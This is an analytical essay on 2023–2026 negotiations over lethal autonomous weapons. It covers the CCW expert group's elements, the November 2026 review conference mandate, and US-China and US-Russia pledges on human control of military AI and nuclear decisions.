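In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Elements are parts of a possible agreement, such as a definition or a prohibition. An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same paragraphs.

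Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it had met formally for 30 days over three years (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). From its second session in 2024, the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations proposed changes. He thought the draft had moved delegations from stating political positions to discussing legal and military detail.

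The group adopted the final elements on 4 September 2026. They include a characterization of LAWS, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. The elements are not binding, but the American delegate called the result a significant accomplishment and said that states had long failed to agree on a shared characterization. Austria thought the result fell well below expectations because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

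The table shows some of what was removed from the draft of 18 December 2025, on which the GGE on LAWS had provisionally reached consensus. Its right-hand column relies on Human Rights Watch, which listed several deletions, and on France, which told the preparatory meeting what was missing from the final text.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applies | Human control should ensure compliance with international law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
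| Ethics | Commanders should have due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account from the design stage | No reference |
| Modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | No provision on legal review of modified weapons |
| Learning during a mission | A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention | No such limit |
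| Testing | States should test weapons, including in realistic simulations | No technical detail on tests |
| Accountability | States must have ways to investigate and report incidents | Accountability in principle, but little on how to apply it |

On the first row, in den Bosch described the final standard slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. Under either description, the elements do not cover the law on when a state may resort to force, which matters more for escalation.

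The missing rule on modified weapons could also make accidental escalation more likely. Suppose a navy's lawyers approve an armed patrol boat, and a later software update makes it quicker to classify an approaching vessel as hostile. Under the December draft, the navy should review the update because it significantly affects how the boat selects targets. The September elements leave that review to the navy's own policy and any treaties its government has already joined. The December rule was only a "should", but it would have given other governments a reason to ask about the update.

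Human Rights Watch also found that the final text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. If a system is explainable, a user can find out why it reached a result, such as labelling a ship as hostile. A traceable system leaves records that let investigators reconstruct what it did. None of the four words appears in the December 2025 draft, so their supporters must have added or restored them during 2026 and lost them within months. The negotiating group therefore rejected a recent addition, not wording it had provisionally accepted in December.

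Part of the idea of predictability remains, although the word was removed. According to in den Bosch, the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. No similar requirement replaces reliability. An officer who knows that his drone attacks the wrong vessel once in fifty engagements would meet the requirement to understand the weapon, though he would still have to obey the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

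Two diplomats told Reuters that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions although most countries at the meeting supported the draft, according to Defense News. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots blamed the two countries and their allies. None of these accounts assigns each deletion to one government, so it is hard to establish which government asked for which change.

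Russia is the most likely opponent of including the same four words, because it had rejected them in a 2025 paper on military AI as having no general relation to law. The American delegate said only that the group had needed more time to agree when and how states should review modified weapons. That may be true, but the December draft already contained a provision on the subject, so at least one government must have stopped accepting it.

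Those who accepted the deletions could reasonably argue that a weaker text that Washington and Moscow accept may be a better start than a stronger one they reject. In the last week, one diplomat feared that the group would end with no text at all. The need for consensus also encourages cuts, because a chair who wants a result will usually have to drop something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draft has ten disputed paragraphs and that each of the three powers has a 90 percent chance of accepting any one of them. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all three would accept all ten paragraphs would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent.

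### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. Before the conference opened on 16 November, governments and campaigners proposed very different mandates.

| Proposal | Legal force of the result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate an agreement (ICRC and campaigners) | Binding | One year |
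| Negotiate a protocol (the conference's chair) | Binding | Two years |
| Continue talks on an instrument (United States) | Non-binding | Five years |
| Adopted on 21 November: "elaborate" an instrument | Left open | Two years |

The United States argued in September that the work needed more annual sessions and specialist subgroups, because delegates would have to discuss law and technology in more detail than before. This is a fair point, since the subject is complicated, but five years is a long time for states to build weapons without new rules. The American delegate suggested that states meanwhile tell each other how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, as a confidence-building measure. India made a similar suggestion.

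Russia had not announced a position before the conference, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). But at the preparatory meeting it had said that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) should remain a forum for discussion. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether that mandate should include negotiations. Panama doubted that another round of discussions was worth the cost. If states refused to negotiate, Panama wanted to cut the group's meetings to five days.

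Accounts differ on what Britain, France and Germany wanted. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that all three proposed negotiating an instrument while leaving open whether it would be legally binding. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a summary from before the conference ended, describes a French plan to combine binding and non-binding rules. According to Head Topics, the German foreign ministry told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but might support another mandate that could win consensus. In September Britain had asked only for a new mandate that built on the GGE's results.

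These positions are less contradictory than they look. France had said in September that it would like a mandate to negotiate but would work with others on one that everyone could accept. Reporters would therefore hear different answers depending on whether they asked what France preferred or what it would accept. Each compromise helped keep Washington in the talks, but it also showed Washington and Moscow in advance that the Europeans would settle for less.

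On the first day of the conference, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Delegates had to continue informally. A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking. On the Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

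The obstruction also kept the conference from carrying out its planned review of the convention's existing protocols on mines, booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The United States joined Russia in opposing extra discussions on incendiary weapons.

Russia may not have objected to observers only because of autonomous weapons. It had raised the same objection in November 2024, when the GGE's mandate still had two years to run. Its quarrel with the European Union over Ukraine could explain part of its behaviour in both years. But the delay also helped Russia on autonomous weapons, because it left less time to discuss the mandate and made almost any result look like a success.

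Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, following hours of argument about a few words. About 100 countries had supported binding rules. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in favour of negotiations in September, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

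Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as saying that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The members therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. Thöni said that governments would decide in two years whether to make it binding. The Los Angeles Times reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that people could see the outcome positively or negatively, and urged states to begin work the following Monday.

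The new mandate is a small step forward. From 2023 the group had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it has to produce the instrument itself. The United States accepted two years instead of five. But neither the United States nor Russia has promised to accept a treaty, and each can still block the final text.

The CCW's history shows that an open mandate can lead to binding rules. In December 2002 its members told an earlier group of experts to negotiate an instrument on shells and bombs left unexploded after a war, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. They adopted a binding protocol less than a year later, and the United States, China and Russia all joined it. In 2007 the members told a group to negotiate a proposal on cluster munitions, but the negotiations failed in 2011. Both mandates used the word "negotiate", so that word cannot explain why the outcomes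 differed.

How much each text required states to change is a better explanation. The protocol on unexploded weapons mainly requires states to record what they fire and help clear it up afterwards, and many of its duties apply only where feasible. The cluster munitions proposal would have required some armies to give up weapons they still wanted. An instrument on autonomous weapons could resemble either, depending on what states put in it. If they turn the September elements into a treaty without adding much, the three powers might well join, because they would have to change very little.

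### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

Direct talks between the United States and China have produced shorter texts on a narrower subject. In November 2023, shortly before Presidents Biden and Xi met in California, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. The presidents made no such pledge and announced only that their governments would discuss the risks of AI.

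American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. They held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the consultations in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks were still suspended when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

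The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If a president ordered a nuclear strike because of a false missile warning from a faulty program, a person would still have made the decision, and nobody would have broken the promise. American policy since 2022 has gone further by requiring people to take part in actions critical to informing the president's decision, such as assessing a warning. The Lima sentence would not require a person to assess warnings, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

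The two governments made the nuclear half of the pledge a year later than the newspaper had predicted, and they did not make the half about drones. One likely reason is that both want drones that keep working under jamming, while neither is known to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about advanced AI. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides also planned a memorandum on military crises.

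A channel for incidents would be useful in cases like the Chinese ship that American forces almost boarded in spring 2026. If they had boarded it, Washington could have used the channel to explain that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. This would have helped only if Washington had admitted the embarrassing mistake quickly and someone with authority in Beijing had answered and believed the explanation.

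Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while delegates to the review conference were still arguing in Geneva. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which is compatible with Rediff's report that Xi stressed human control. But Bessent's description of an agreement and Xi's statement of his position are not a jointly signed text, so each government could cite its own version if they later disagreed about what they had promised.

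The understanding concerns "major military actions", a term that the two governments have not defined. If the term means nuclear strikes or the opening of a war, the understanding adds little to the Lima statement and does not apply to a drone boat that sinks a single ship. If it means any attack that kills people, the understanding covers the automatic guns and missiles that defend warships. The navies could argue that a person takes part when the crew switches the gun on. By that standard, an officer also takes part when he launches a drone that picks its own targets an hour later, and the understanding would rule out almost nothing.

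The planned boarding of the Chinese ship shows another weakness in the Shenzhen understanding. Human participation helps only if people have the time and information to notice an error. People took part at every stage, from the analyst who used the chatbot to the commanders, so going ahead with the boarding would have complied with the understanding even on a strict reading.

The planned memorandum could make these terms more precise, as annexes did for a 2014 agreement between the two defence ministries. The ministries agreed to notify each other of "major military activities", a phrase as vague as the one from Shenzhen, but the annexes named particular subjects, including new defence policies and the observation of exercises. An annex on AI could list the actions that need an officer's approval, starting with attacks on crewed ships and early-warning radars.

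### Talks with Russia and among all three powers

The United States and Russia had a forum where they could have discussed autonomous weapons. Biden and President Vladimir Putin began a dialogue on strategic stability in June 2021, and that autumn their officials set up two expert groups. One was to discuss future arms control and the other "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a phrase broad enough to cover AI and long-range conventional weapons. The delegations last met in January 2022. The United States halted the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

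In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026 if the United States did the same, but the two governments did not reach an agreement. In February 2026 the US military announced that the two countries would restore high-level military contacts. Such contacts could be more useful than a treaty for handling an incident between drones, although they produce no public text to judge them by.

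Talks among all three powers have been rarer because China has refused to join nuclear negotiations while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. In June 2020 American negotiators in Vienna placed Chinese flags in front of empty seats to draw attention to China's absence. All three did sign a statement with Britain and France on 3 January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and soon began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. The statement did not forbid such threats, so Russia could make them without openly contradicting it.

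The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to make the same promise. China came close to doing so in Lima that November, but Russia made no such promise that year. In 2025 Washington and Moscow both voted against a UN resolution on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The vote suggests that the United States preferred agreeing on a statement with one rival to accepting a standard written by many countries, though a government can oppose a particular resolution and still support human control.

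The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026 includes a pledge of dialogue on nuclear risk, but the pledge does not limit any weapons. If the dialogue takes place, AI in nuclear command would be an easier subject than armed drones, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed on a sentence about it that Moscow could adopt. That sentence would do little about a clash between patrol boats, unless the clash led to a war in which someone considered using nuclear weapons.

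### Which talks have yielded agreement

The United States, Russia and China have agreed more easily on the role of people than on the performance of machines. All three accept that people should exercise judgement and bear responsibility, and the United States and China also agree that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Governments already want to control their own forces, and each can decide for itself whether it has kept such a promise. The words that the GGE dropped in September describe how a machine performs. A government that promised reliable weapons might have to disclose how often they attacked the wrong target.

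This weakens the hope that rivals who reject a treaty could at least agree on testing standards. The United States is proud of its tests, and China lists reliability among its own requirements, yet the consensus text does not mention reliability. Outside Geneva, there is better evidence for the hope: Washington and Beijing plan to exchange practices for testing AI models. If that works, they might extend the exchange to the software in patrol craft. But the plan does not yet cover weapons, and it does not include Russia.

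Leaders have agreed faster than officials. One meeting in Lima produced a sentence on nuclear use that officials had failed to agree on for months, whereas the GGE needed 30 days of formal meetings and two and a half years of drafting. A president can overrule a ministry that objects to a phrase. But leaders rarely have time to define their terms, which officials have to do because their governments may have to abide by the definitions. The next president can also ignore a promise that was never written into law.

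Since 2022 the CCW has been the main place where Russia has accepted any wording on autonomous weapons, which is an argument for staying there despite Russia's obstruction. China has accepted texts both in the CCW and in direct talks with the United States. An agreement between the American and Chinese navies would not need Russia's consent, and it would cover the waters where their drones are most likely to meet. It would not cover a clash with Russian forces over the Baltic or the Black Sea.

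Modest agreements may lead to harder ones. The GGE agreed on eleven brief guiding principles in 2019 and a much longer set of elements in 2026, and it now has to write an instrument. The United States and China addressed nuclear weapons in the 2024 Lima statement and "major military actions" in the 2026 Shenzhen understanding. But the wording became vaguer as the subject grew. The Lima statement names one decision that a person must make, whereas nobody knows which decisions the Shenzhen understanding covers.

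A promise is more useful if other governments can tell whether it is being kept. The table shows what compliance with each agreement might look like.

| Agreement | Signs of compliance | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva elements, 2026 | States publish how they review weapons and train their users | Whether the reviews ever stop a weapon |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Public doctrine that gives every launch decision to a named person or office | Whether a secret automatic system exists |
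| AI incident channel, 2026 | Officials answer test calls, and both sides use the channel within hours of an incident | Whether a claim of malfunction is true |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | A shared list of actions, and military orders that require approval for each | How carefully officers examine what they approve |

The incident channel is the easiest to judge. Each side could call the other without warning once a month and record how long it took to reach someone who could speak for the armed forces. An average of ten minutes would be encouraging, but if it took two days, the channel could not help in a fast-moving crisis. A harder but more informative test is whether anyone answers when the two governments are already angry with each other, since China went silent after the balloon incident in 2023.

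To have any effect, the Shenzhen understanding would first have to change military orders. Bessent has no authority over the armed forces, so the Pentagon's updated directive on autonomous weapons will be better evidence of what the United States thinks it promised. If the directive requires an officer to approve attacks on crewed ships, the understanding will have influenced American policy or at least matched it. China publishes much less about its rules, so foreign navies would have to infer them mainly from how its drones behave.

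A rule on reviewing modified weapons is the natural test of whether the United States, Russia and China can agree on any limits to their autonomous weapons at the next sessions in Geneva. France named the lack of such a rule as a gap, the United States said that the issue needed more discussion, and the December 2025 draft already contains usable wording. The rule would reveal no secrets, since each state would conduct its own reviews. But accepting it would be a concession, because it would slow down armies that update their software every few weeks.
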